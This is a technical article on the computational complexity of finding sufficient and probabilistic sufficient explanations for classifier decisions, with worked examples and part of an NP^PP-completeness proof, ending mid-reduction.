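# Probabilistic sufficient explanations and the hardness of approximating their size

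## Sufficient reasons and the cost of finding them exactly

A sufficient explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper, regardless of its content, because it has more than ten pages and uses type smaller than 11 points. Those two features are a sufficient explanation of the rejection, even if the software reads many others.

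A probabilistic sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values keep the output the same for most values of the remaining features. Because it allows exceptions, the set can be much smaller, and so easier for a person to read. Since about 2020, researchers in computational complexity have studied how much computation it takes to find such sets, and whether allowing exceptions reduces it. Making that comparison requires knowing how much computation it takes to find explanations that hold without exception.

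### Completions and sufficient reasons

Let the classifier be a function f that takes d features, each 0 or 1, and returns a class, also 0 or 1. The instance x is the input whose classification needs explaining. For a set S of features, a completion is any input that agrees with x on S and has any values elsewhere, so a set of k features has 2^(d−k) completions. S is a sufficient reason for x if every completion has the same class as x. A sufficient reason is also called an "abductive explanation" or "implicant".

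*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) uses as its example a small detector that reads eight bits and outputs 1 if they contain three consecutive zeros. On the instance 01000010 it outputs 1. Positions 3, 4 and 5 are all zeros, and if they are fixed, the output is 1 for all 32 settings of the other bits. The set {3, 4, 5} is therefore a sufficient reason, as is {4, 5, 6}. No two positions are enough, because setting the other six to 1 leaves at most two zeros.

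The same detector outputs 0 on 11111111. A sufficient reason for this output has to rule out three zeros in a row everywhere, so it must contain at least one position from every window of three consecutive positions. The sets {3, 6} and {1, 4, 5, 8} both do this. No position can be removed from the second set, because removing 1, 4, 5 or 8 would leave the window 1–3, 2–4, 5–7 or 6–8, respectively, with no position in the set.

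*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes minimum sufficient reasons from subset-minimal ones. A minimum sufficient reason, such as {3, 6}, has the fewest features of all sufficient reasons. A subset-minimal one has no proper subset that is also sufficient. Every minimum reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason can be larger than the minimum, as {1, 4, 5, 8} is, with twice as many features as {3, 6}.

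### Deleting features one at a time

A simple algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason. It starts with all d features, which are always sufficient together, and considers each one once, in any order. It drops a feature if the current set would still be sufficient without it, and otherwise keeps it permanently. This takes d checks.

The algorithm processes 01000010 from left to right by dropping positions 1, 2 and 3, keeping 4, 5 and 6 because it has to, and dropping the last two. From right to left, it ends with {3, 4, 5}. On 11111111, the order also changes the size of the result. Left to right gives {3, 6}, but an order that begins with positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 drops all four and must then keep {1, 4, 5, 8}.

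The result is subset-minimal because fixing more features only removes completions, so any set that contains a sufficient reason is itself a sufficient reason. Suppose the algorithm returned S, and some proper subset T of S were also sufficient. Take a feature i that is in S but not in T. When the algorithm tested i, its current set contained all of S, so removing i left a set that still contained T and was therefore sufficient. The algorithm would then have dropped i, which contradicts i being in S. This argument fails if a few completions are allowed to disagree, because fixing one more feature can then increase the proportion that disagree, and testing single deletions no longer guarantees a subset-minimal set.

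Finding a subset-minimal reason therefore takes d sufficiency checks, and for some classifiers each check requires a lot of computation.

### The complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists usually count such algorithms as efficient, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that they can solve.

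A question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300, but a list of 300 names is easy to verify. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a Boolean formula true. A question belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. Whether S is a sufficient reason is a coNP question for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, since one completion with a different class shows that S is not sufficient.

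A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B quickly converts each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would give one for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) give an example directly relevant to the deletion algorithm in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. To test whether a formula α on d − 1 variables is satisfiable, they build a classifier on d features that outputs 1 when α is true and at least one feature is 0, and they ask for an explanation of the all-ones input, whose class is 0. If α is unsatisfiable, the classifier always outputs 0, and the empty set is the only subset-minimal reason. If some assignment satisfies α, adding a 0 in the extra position gives an input of class 1, so the empty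 set is not sufficient. An algorithm that returned even one subset-minimal reason would therefore decide satisfiability, because the reason is empty exactly when α is unsatisfiable. Finding such a reason is thus NP-hard for classifiers that can express arbitrary formulas.

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves any instance of some fixed problem in a single step. For instance, a program with a satisfiability oracle can write down a formula and immediately learn whether it is satisfiable. The oracle is written as an exponent, so NP^NP, usually written Σ₂ᵖ, contains the problems that one can solve by guessing a candidate and checking it with an NP oracle. "Does x have a sufficient reason with at most k features?" is one of these problems, because one can guess the set and then use the oracle to check whether any completion gets a different classification from x.

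Working with probabilities involves counting. #P is the class of problems that involve counting certificates rather than deciding whether one exists, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula or the completions with a given class. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recalls Toda's result that the entire polynomial-time hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and Σ₂ᵖ, reduces to #P.

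PP is the class of yes-or-no versions of counting problems, such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. A single assignment out of 2^d can change the answer, so random sampling does not settle it. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can answer correctly with probability at least two thirds on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error probability arbitrarily small.

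The difference between the two classes is easiest to see in a promise problem, where the algorithm has to be right only on inputs that satisfy a stated condition. Suppose a formula is promised to be true on either at least 60 per cent of assignments or fewer than 40 per cent. By the bound that Wäldchen and colleagues use, checking 55 random assignments is enough to tell which, with a probability of error of at most one third. Without the promise, the problem is as hard as PP.

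NP^PP combines guessing with an oracle for majority questions. Its standard complete problem is E-Maj-Sat, which is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ, so any NP^PP-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

When finding an exact minimum is too hard, one can look for a set that is not much larger. An algorithm has approximation factor r if the size it returns is never more than r times the smallest possible size. With factor 2, for example, it returns at most six features when the minimum is three. Returning all d features trivially achieves factor d (as long as the minimum is not zero), so only factors well below d are of interest. The deletion algorithm's factor is only slightly better than d. Suppose a classifier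 outputs 1 if feature 1 is on or if all the others are on, and we want to explain the all-ones input. Feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason. But if the algorithm tries feature 1 first, it drops it because the other d − 1 features are still sufficient, and then it can't drop any of those.

Almost all hardness results in this field assume P ≠ NP, the conjecture that satisfiability has no polynomial-time algorithm. It was still open in early December 2026, though AI systems had settled several related problems over the previous year. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. The two companies had earlier refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time even for formulas with three literals per clause. Aaronson now puts his confidence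 in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. The refutation does not affect NP-hardness results, but finer bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

### What a minimum reason costs

Barceló and colleagues determined how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for linear models, NP-complete for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU neural networks. The table lists this problem as "minimum", alongside the complexity of related tasks.

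| Classifier | Check one set | Find a subset-minimal reason | Minimum reason | Count completions of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |

A linear model outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. For such a model, a greedy method finds a minimum sufficient reason. The worst completion sets every free feature with a negative weight to 1 and every other free feature to 0, so fixing a feature raises the worst-case sum by an amount that does not depend on what else is fixed. The method sorts the features by that amount and fixes them in descending order until the worst-case sum reaches the threshold. For example, suppose the model outputs 1 when 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ +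 x₄ is at least 2, and the instance is (1, 1, 0, 1). With nothing fixed, the worst-case sum is −2. Fixing feature 1 raises it to 1, and fixing feature 2 as well raises it to 3, so {1, 2} is a minimum reason.

Decision trees do not allow this, because how much fixing one feature helps depends on which others are fixed. Barceló and colleagues show this with a reduction from the dominating-set problem on directed acyclic graphs, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has an incoming edge from one of them. Their tree has one feature per vertex and checks the vertices from last to first. When it reaches a vertex whose feature is 0, it stops and outputs 1 if any vertex with an edge into that vertex has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. If no feature is 0, it outputs 1. For the all-ones instance, the sufficient reasons are exactly the dominating sets, so finding a smallest one is NP-hard,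 even though checking any given set takes linear time.

Audemard and colleagues list "minimum-cardinality explanations" among the things one can compute efficiently for decision trees. This does not contradict the NP-hardness of finding a minimum sufficient reason, because their term refers to another input of the same class that has as few 1s as possible, all of them in places where x also has a 1.

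The last column of the table matters when an explanation no longer has to guarantee the prediction, because this weaker requirement can be harder to verify. For a linear model, checking that all completions agree only requires checking the worst case, but counting how many agree is #P-complete.

### From circuits to neural networks

Many of the proofs concern Boolean circuits, which compute their output with AND, OR and NOT gates, and not neural networks. The results carry over because a network can imitate a circuit gate by gate. A ReLU network consists of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant and replace a negative result by 0, so that relu(z) = max(0, z). On inputs that are 0 or 1,

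- NOT a equals relu(1 − a),
- a AND b equals relu(a + b − 1),
- a OR b equals 1 − relu(1 − a − b).

Wäldchen and colleagues represent the circuit for "x₁ and x₂, or not x₃" as a ReLU network. Its first layer computes h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = relu(1 − x₃), and its output is 1 − relu(1 − h₁ − h₂). All weights and constants are −1, 0 or 1. For circuits of any shape, Barceló and colleagues add units that copy a bit to the next layer, so that gates at different depths line up, and give weight 0 to connections the circuit lacks. The translation takes polynomial time, and the network computes the same function as the circuit, so it has the same sufficient reasons. Explaining ReLU networks is therefore at least as hard as explaining circuits, because an efficient method for all ReLU networks would also explain all circuits.

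This result concerns the worst case. The networks in such proofs are built from formulas rather than trained on data, and a trained network may well be easier to explain than the hardest network of its size. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their analysis.

### Why exact reasons grow large

Even when an exact reason can be computed in reasonable time, it may be of little use because it can include most of the input. In the detector example, three features explain the output for any string with three zeros in a row, whether the string has eight bits or 3,000. But for a string of 3,000 ones, a minimum reason has 1,000 features, because it must include at least one of every three neighbouring positions. If all three were left free, they could all be zero, which would flip the output.

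Image classifiers resemble the second case. Wäldchen and colleagues point to adversarial patches, small regions that an attacker can fill in to change the predicted class. Suppose that in a 224-by-224-pixel image, an attacker could do this with any 16-by-16 square. Then a sufficient reason must fix at least one pixel in every such square. The image divides into 196 of these squares, so the reason must include pixels from every part of it, even empty background. One pixel per square is only the minimum, because an attacker who can't change one pixel can still change the other 255. If any m free pixels, wherever they lie, are enough to flip the class, a sufficient reason can leave at most m − 1 pixels free.

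An exact reason can be large whatever the size of the object in the picture. The explanation for a photograph of a bird in an empty sky consists largely of sky, because guaranteeing the class means ruling out even fillings of the sky that no camera would record. Bassan and colleagues describe excessive size as a common criticism of exact reasons, and it is the main motive for requiring only that most completions keep the class.

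## Replacing certainty with high probability

An exact reason for the bird photograph includes much of the sky because some values of those pixels would change the class, even if random values would almost never do so. A probabilistic explanation fixes only enough features to make a change of class unlikely when the others take random values.

### The agreement probability

To test a set S of features on an instance x, keep the features in S at their values in x and choose each of the others by a fair coin flip. The agreement probability of S is the probability that the resulting completion z has the same class as x:

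Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S].

S is a δ-sufficient reason for x if its agreement probability is at least δ, a threshold between 0 and 1. Wäldchen and colleagues defined this as a "δ-relevant set" in a paper first circulated in 2019. At δ = 1, a δ-sufficient reason is the same as an exact sufficient reason. The full set of d features always has agreement probability 1, so every instance has a δ-sufficient reason at every threshold. The aim is to find one with as few features as possible.

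The detector for three consecutive zeros outputs 0 on 11111111, and an exact reason for this, such as {3, 6}, needs two positions. The empty set has agreement 0.58, because 149 of the 256 eight-bit strings contain no three consecutive zeros. If position 3 alone is fixed, 96 of the 128 completions get class 0, which raises the agreement to 0.75, so one position is enough at δ = 0.75.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) extends the notion from sets of features to linear constraints. An explanation consists of weights w, and only inputs z with w·z = w·x count. If all the weights are 1, for instance, the explanation fixes how many features are on but not which ones. The earlier complexity results all concern sets of features.

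### Anchors and average scores

Explanation methods were estimating the probability that a prediction stays the same before anyone asked how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an "anchor", a set of constraints that the instance satisfies, such as "education no higher than high school". The precision of an anchor is the probability that a random input satisfying the constraints gets the same prediction, and the method searches for the shortest anchor with precision at least 1 − ε. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published the widely used version in 2018. Among the anchors that reach the precision threshold, it searches for the one with the largest coverage, the probability that a random input satisfies the constraints. *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that a model classified as positive,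 in which four words form an anchor with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12.

An anchor that fixes some features at their values in x is almost a δ-sufficient reason. The main difference is that the random inputs come from small changes around x instead of uniformly from all completions. The method also treats the classifier as a black box and estimates precision by sampling, so the rule meets the threshold only with some chosen confidence in the formal statement given by *MAnchors* (2025). Wäldchen and colleagues observe that looking for large coverage is equivalent to looking for small size under the uniform distribution, since a set of k binary features has coverage 2^(−k).

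A second line of work used average scores. In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) consider classifiers that return a score between 0 and 1 and choose class 1 when the score is at least 0.5. If some features are missing, they average the score over the values those features could take, weighted by a model of the data. To explain a decision for class 1, they remove each feature in turn. A feature supports the decision if the average score without it is no higher than the original score, and opposes the decision otherwise. Their explanation is the smallest set of supporting features that, together with all the opposing ones, keeps the average score at or above 0.5. Because the opposing features stay fixed, the chosen features have to outweigh all the evidence against the decision.

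If every score is exactly 0 or 1, the average score is the proportion of completions in class 1, and the condition amounts to requiring an agreement probability of about one half, apart from the special role of the opposing features. With scores in between, the average score and the agreement probability can differ. For example, if a quarter of the completions score 0.99 and the rest score 0.45, the average is 0.585, which is above the threshold, although three quarters of the completions get the other class.

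Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, worked out how much agreement a given average score guarantees. Let T be the score needed for class 1, E the average score over the completions, U an upper bound on their scores, and p the agreement probability. Completions that disagree score below T and the others score at most U, so E < T(1 − p) + Up, which rearranges to

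p > (E − T) / (U − T).

With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an average score of 0.9 guarantees agreement above 0.8. In the example with scores of 0.99 and 0.45, the bound guarantees only 0.17, and the true agreement is 0.25.

Wang and colleagues prefer the average score because it reflects how confident the classifier is and because, for some classifiers, including decision forests, it can be computed efficiently under a suitable model of the data. Computing the agreement probability, by contrast, is NP-hard even for very simple models. They also make size the constraint rather than the goal. The user sets a maximum number of features, and a beam search looks for the set within that limit with the highest average score.

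### How much smaller a reason can get

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example in which replacing certainty with high probability makes the explanation far smaller. Their model has 1,000 features. Feature 1 has weight 1,000, the other 999 have weight 1 each, and the output is 1 when the weighted sum is at least 1,250. In the instance being explained, every feature is on.

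An exact reason must keep the sum at 1,250 or more even if every free feature is 0. The 999 light features cannot reach 1,250 without feature 1, so the smallest exact reasons consist of feature 1 and any 250 others, 251 features in all.

If only feature 1 is fixed, the output stays at 1 whenever at least 250 of the other 999 features are on. On average about 500 are on, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count below 250 would be more than 15 standard deviations below the mean. Subercaseaux and colleagues put the agreement probability at 0.999999 or more, which is very cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, gives a failure probability below 10^(−54). Any set without feature 1 has an agreement probability of at most one half, because feature 1 is off in half of its completions and the sum then cannot reach 1,250.

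Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on the limits of human information processing to support the view that more than nine features are probably too many for a person. By that standard, every exact reason in this example is too large, while the probabilistic one is about as simple as a reason can be.

The saving can also be negligible. For a string of 3,000 ones, the three-zeros detector outputs 0, and a minimum exact reason has 1,000 features. If agreement only has to be 0.5, the smallest reason still has 997. It leaves one stretch of nine positions free, where 274 of the 512 possible fillings avoid three zeros in a row, and elsewhere it never leaves more than two neighbouring positions free. Saving a fourth feature would push agreement below one half. Exceptions are more common here than in the linear model, because random bits soon produce three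 zeros in a row but practically never leave 750 of 999 features off.

Results on real data also depend on the data set. Wang and colleagues trained decision forests on census records with 11 features and used brute force to find the smallest exact reasons, which contained 4.3 features on average, or 39 per cent. Two features, or 18 per cent, were enough for an agreement of 0.95 under their model of the data, averaged over instances, though some explanations fell below that. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s with 784 pixels, ten pixels gave an average agreement of 0.99.

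### Small changes in the threshold

Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who asks why her loan application failed and receives a reason that holds for 95 per cent of applicants with the same profile. She would probably not mind if the true figure were 94.9997 per cent. But a small change in the threshold can greatly change the size of the smallest reason.

They prove this for linear models. For any δ between 0 and 1, any ε > 0 with δ + ε ≤ 1, and any small positive constant γ, there are linear models with d features, and input instances, for which raising the threshold from δ to δ + ε multiplies the size of the smallest reason by a factor of order at least d^(1/2 − γ).

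The models in the proof resemble the one with 1,000 features. Feature 1 has weight 1, each of n other features has weight 1/m, and the threshold is 2. The instance again has every feature on. Once feature 1 is fixed, the output is 1 exactly when at least m of the others are on, and a suitable choice of n and m makes this probability slightly higher than δ. So feature 1 alone is a δ-sufficient reason.

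Fixing one more feature helps only in completions where that feature was off and exactly m − 1 of the others were on. The probability of any particular number of heads in n coin flips is at most about 1/√n, so each extra feature raises the agreement by at most about that much. Raising the agreement by ε therefore takes on the order of ε√n features.

For example, with a million light features and m = 500,000, one feature is enough at δ = 0.50, but δ = 0.51 requires 26 features. With four million light features and m = 2,000,000, δ = 0.51 requires 51.

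Like exact reasons, δ-sufficient reasons are generally not unique. Wäldchen and colleagues add that even where the smallest set is unique, a slight change in δ can replace it with a set that shares none of its features. For example, suppose a classifier with five features outputs 1 if features 2 and 3 are both on, or if feature 1 is on and features 4 and 5 are not both on. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has class 1, the only smallest reason at δ = 0.8 is {1}, with agreement 13/16. At δ = 0.9 it is {2, 3}, with agreement 1.

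The answer at δ = 0.8 is also misleading. In this instance features 4 and 5 are both on, so the part of the rule that mentions feature 1 does not apply, and the output is 1 only because features 2 and 3 are on. Feature 1 predicts class 1 well over random completions, but switching it off here would not change the output. A subset-minimal exact reason could not include feature 1, because every exact reason here must contain features 2 and 3, and those two are already sufficient.

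### More features can mean less agreement

An exact reason stays sufficient when a feature is added, but adding one to a δ-sufficient reason can bring its agreement below δ. For example, let f be the function of three binary features that outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise, so x = (1, 1, 1) has class 1. If the free features are drawn uniformly at random, the agreement is 5/8 when no features are fixed and 1/2 when any one is fixed to its value in x. The empty set is therefore δ-sufficient for δ = 5/8, but no single feature is.

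| Features fixed | Completions | Completions with class 1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| any one | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.6, the empty set and the full set of three features both qualify, but no set in between does. The algorithm that deletes one feature at a time starts with all three. Dropping any one of them lowers the agreement to 1/2, so the algorithm returns all three, although the minimum is zero. To reach the empty set, it would have to pass through sets that do not qualify.

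Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a classifier that tells cats from dogs and answers "cat" for a picture containing both. An explanation that fixes the pixels showing the cat makes that answer likely, but also fixing the pixels showing the dog makes it less likely, because the dog is evidence against "cat".

Adding a feature can also lower agreement in a majority vote of three features. On the instance (1, 1, 0), whose class is 1, fixing feature 1 gives agreement 3/4. Also fixing feature 3, which votes against the class, reduces this to 1/2. In the table, however, no feature opposes the class. The three features are interchangeable, and agreement falls because of how they combine. Leaving opposing features out of the explanation would therefore not ensure that adding features never lowers agreement.

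### What a rare exception can be

Even a threshold of 0.999999 allows one completion in a million to have the other class. With 100 free bits there are about 1.3 × 10^30 completions, so about 10^24 of them can be exceptions.

These exceptions can follow a systematic pattern. A particular pattern in 20 of the free bits occurs in one completion out of 2^20, slightly less than one in a million, so a classifier could reverse its decision on every input that contains the pattern and the explanation would still meet the threshold. An adversarial patch is a pattern of this kind, and a probabilistic reason is smaller than an exact one partly because it does not have to rule such patches out. Its guarantee applies only when the free features take random values, so it does not cover inputs where someone has chosen them.

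Whether rare exceptions matter depends on the use. The bank customer wants to know why applicants like her usually fail, and a one-in-a-million exception doesn't make the answer less useful to her. Someone who has to certify that a fixed set of sensor readings always triggers an alarm needs an exact reason.

### Which completions should count

The agreement probability depends on how the free features are chosen. The simplest rule is to set each one by a fair coin flip, but most images generated this way look like static, and most loan applicants have combinations of features that no real person could have.

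Wäldchen and colleagues defend the uniform distribution with the example of a faulty classifier that is meant to recognise boats but recognises water. Suppose the free pixels come from a model of real photographs, in which boats are always on water. If an explanation fixes the boat, the model fills in water around it, the classifier still outputs "boat", and the boat passes as a sufficient reason. A distribution that ignores this connection, such as the uniform one, fills the surroundings with something else. The output then stays the same only if the explanation fixes the water, which exposes the fault.

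Two features are enough to reproduce the effect. Let the first feature be 1 when there is a boat and the second be 1 when there is water. The classifier returns the second feature, and both features are 1 in the instance. If the two features are always equal in the data, fixing the boat feature gives agreement 1 under the data distribution but only 1/2 under the uniform distribution. Fixing the water feature gives agreement 1 under both.

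Wang and colleagues argue for using the data distribution. A classifier learns from examples, so there is no reason to expect it to behave sensibly on inputs that look nothing like them. The person who wants the explanation may also have little interest in how the classifier responds to improbable or impossible inputs.

They tested anchors on the images of 3s and 5s with a precision target of 0.95, but agreement measured under a learned model of such images averaged only 0.66 over 50 test images. Their own explanations reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it searches with the same data model used to compute the score. On the census data the anchors averaged 0.98, so the choice of random inputs does not always make such a difference. *GANchors* (2019) similarly argues that the altered images used to compute anchors do not represent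 the data the model was trained for, and uses a generative model to produce more realistic ones.

I would not expect either choice to suit every purpose.

Someone looking for faults in a classifier needs inputs that break the usual correlations, as the boat example shows. A statement about real applicants is more useful to the bank customer.

The choice of distribution also affects how hard the computation is. Khosravi and colleagues prove that if the distribution comes from a general probabilistic graphical model, computing an average score can be #P-hard even for a classifier that returns the value of one feature, so all the difficulty lies in the distribution. With the uniform distribution, any difficulty must come from the classifier or from the search for a set. A hardness result for the uniform distribution also applies to every family of distributions that includes it. Wäldchen and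 colleagues conjecture that their results also hold for many of the local distributions that anchors use.

### Inputs that contain other inputs

So far, fixing all the features has always given agreement 1. This can fail for texts and molecules, because one complete input can be part of another. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on agreement for such inputs. Their explanations select a part of the input, such as a substring or a subgraph, and they measure agreement over every input that contains this part. For example, the review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole first review is not a sufficient reason for its class.

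Let c be the probability that a random input contains all of x, and let m be the proportion of those inputs that have the same class as x. Then no explanation of x can have an agreement probability above

1 − c(1 − m).

The proof uses the fact that an explanation is part of x, so every input that contains x also contains the explanation. Inputs that contain x but have a different class are therefore exceptions to the explanation, and they make up a share c(1 − m) of all inputs. The agreement probability is calculated only over inputs that contain the explanation, and exceptions make up at least c(1 − m) of these. If 10 per cent of inputs contain x and half of those have another class, no explanation of x can have an agreement probability above 0.95.

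Weinbauer and colleagues computed the bound for ten data sets of molecules, proteins, peptides and film-review phrases, using the labels in the data as the classes. In nine of the ten, at least one input is part of another input with a different label. The lowest bound for any input was 0.73 in MUTAG, a set of 183 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and 0.58 in PROTEINS. In ENZYMES it was 0.18, which is possible only because one graph is part of at least 82 per cent of the graphs in the data set. In two of the nine, the lowest bound was above 0.99. These figures are for the worst input in each set, and a typical input may have a much higher bound.

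The bound does not restrict classifiers with a fixed number of features. Only x itself agrees with x on all d features, so m = 1 and the limit is 1.

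## The proof that finding a small probable explanation is NP^PP-complete

A δ-sufficient reason always exists, but deciding whether a small one exists is hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, the following problem is NP^PP-complete: given a Boolean circuit f, an instance x and a number k, decide whether x has a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features.

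The threshold δ is fixed rather than given as part of the input, so each δ defines a separate problem. All of these problems are NP^PP-complete, so choosing a convenient threshold such as 0.5 or 0.99 does not make the problem easier. An earlier version of the proof, in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), covered only thresholds of at least one half.

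The theorem also holds for ReLU networks, since they can simulate circuits. Wäldchen and colleagues add that networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent the circuits in their proof, so limiting depth or weight size would not remove the hardness.

Bassan and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about CNF classifiers. A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables and negated variables. The proof starts from such a formula but turns it into a circuit of a different form, so the theorem does not cover CNF classifiers. This gap affects their extension of the result to tree ensembles. A small forest can represent a CNF formula, with one tree per clause, but small forests cannot represent every small circuit, so hardness for ensembles needs a separate proof.

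### Guessing a set and checking it

One half of the proof shows that the problem belongs to NP^PP. The algorithm guesses a set S of at most k features and uses the oracle to check whether the agreement probability of S is at least δ. The only complication is that a PP oracle decides whether more than half of all random choices satisfy a condition, and δ may not be one half.

Suppose x has class 1 (if it has class 0, negate the circuit). With three free features, every agreement probability is a multiple of 1/8, so for δ = 0.7 a set with probability 6/8 qualifies and a set with 5/8 does not. Add two random bits and require, besides class 1, that at least one of them is 1. This extra condition holds with probability 3/4, so it lowers 6/8 to 9/16, which is more than half, and 5/8 to 15/32, which is less. By deciding whether the new probability is more than half, the oracle therefore also decides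 whether the original one reaches 0.7. For thresholds of one half or less, requiring either class 1 or the extra condition, rather than both, raises the probabilities instead.

With more free features, the possible probabilities lie closer together, so we must choose the extra condition's probability more precisely. To get close to 0.7, for example, we can start with a condition that holds when one random bit is 1, which has probability 0.5. Also accepting the case where two new bits are both 1 raises the probability to 0.625. Doing the same with three more bits raises it to 0.672, and with another four to 0.692. Each new block is as short as possible without overshooting the target, which at least halves the remaining error. The error must be on the order of 2^(−d), so about d blocks are enough, with on the order of d² bits in total.

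### The problem to reduce from

The other half of the proof shows that every problem in NP^PP reduces to finding a small δ-sufficient reason. Reducing one NP^PP-complete problem is enough, and Wäldchen and colleagues use E-Maj-Sat. This problem asks whether the first k variables of a CNF formula Φ can be set so that Φ is true for more than half of the settings of the remaining variables.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced E-Maj-Sat and proved it NP^PP-complete in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. Any NP^PP computation can be rearranged so that it guesses a string and then makes a single majority query to its oracle. A formula can encode that query, as in the classic proof that satisfiability is NP-complete. The first k variables represent the guess, and the others represent the random choices.

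In E-Maj-Sat, one can set the first k variables to any values. In an explanation, each feature either keeps its value in x or stays random, the fixed features can come from anywhere in the input, and the resulting probability must reach δ instead of exceeding one half. The reduction removes these differences one at a time.

### Two copies of each variable

Call the first k variables u₁ to u_k and the remaining ones r. For each u_i, the reduction adds a copy v_i, and it adds one further bit t that serves as a coin. The new circuit outputs

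Φ(u, r) XOR (t AND (u ≠ v)),

where u ≠ v means that at least one variable differs from its copy. In the instance to be explained, every u_i is 0, every v_i is 1 and everything else is 0. Fixing u_i therefore stands for the choice "0", and fixing v_i stands for the choice "1".

If all the copies match, the circuit computes Φ. If any pair differs, it computes Φ XOR t, which is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever Φ is, because t is a fair coin. So only completions in which all the copies match can move the overall probability away from 1/2.

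Take Φ = u AND (r₁ OR r₂) with k = 1. Setting u to 1 makes Φ true for three quarters of the assignments to r₁ and r₂, so the answer to E-Maj-Sat is "yes". The new circuit has features u, v, r₁, r₂ and t, and the instance is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). At this stage, the explanation may use only u and v.

| Features fixed | Probability that u = v | Output 1 when u = v | Output 1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
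| u = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| neither | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| both | 0 | does not occur | 1/2 |

Only fixing v, which stands for u = 1, gives a probability above one half.

The same holds for any k. Suppose the explanation fixes exactly one feature of each pair, and let p be the share of settings of r that make Φ true under the corresponding choice of u. All the copies match with probability 2^(−k), so the output is 1 with probability

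1/2 + (p − 1/2) / 2^k,

which exceeds one half exactly when p does. A set that fixes both features of a pair forces a mismatch and gets exactly one half. If a set fixes neither, its probability is the average of the two values it would have after adding u_i or v_i, just as 7/16 is the average of 1/4 and 5/8. At least one of the two additions therefore does no harm. So if any set exceeds one half, then some set with exactly one feature from each pair does too, and the features in it spell out a solution to E-Maj-Sat.

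These figures are the probabilities that the circuit outputs 1. They are not yet agreement probabilities, because the circuit outputs 0 on the instance (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The last step of the reduction corrects this.

### Keeping the choice among the intended features

If an explanation could also fix the other features, it could qualify even when the answer to E-Maj-Sat is "no". For example, let Φ be u AND NOT r₁. With u = 1, the formula is true for exactly half the settings of r₁, so the answer is "no". But the instance has r₁ = 0, and fixing that along with v = 1 raises the probability of output 1 to 3/4.

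The intended features are the u_i and the v_i, K = 2k in total. The next step allows the explanation to fix any K features but makes it pointless to fix the wrong ones. Each intended feature gets a helper, which is 1 in the instance, and a clause that is true if the feature has its value in the instance or the helper is 1. The circuit outputs 1 only if all K clauses are true. The XOR of three new bits replaces each of the other features (t and the variables in r).

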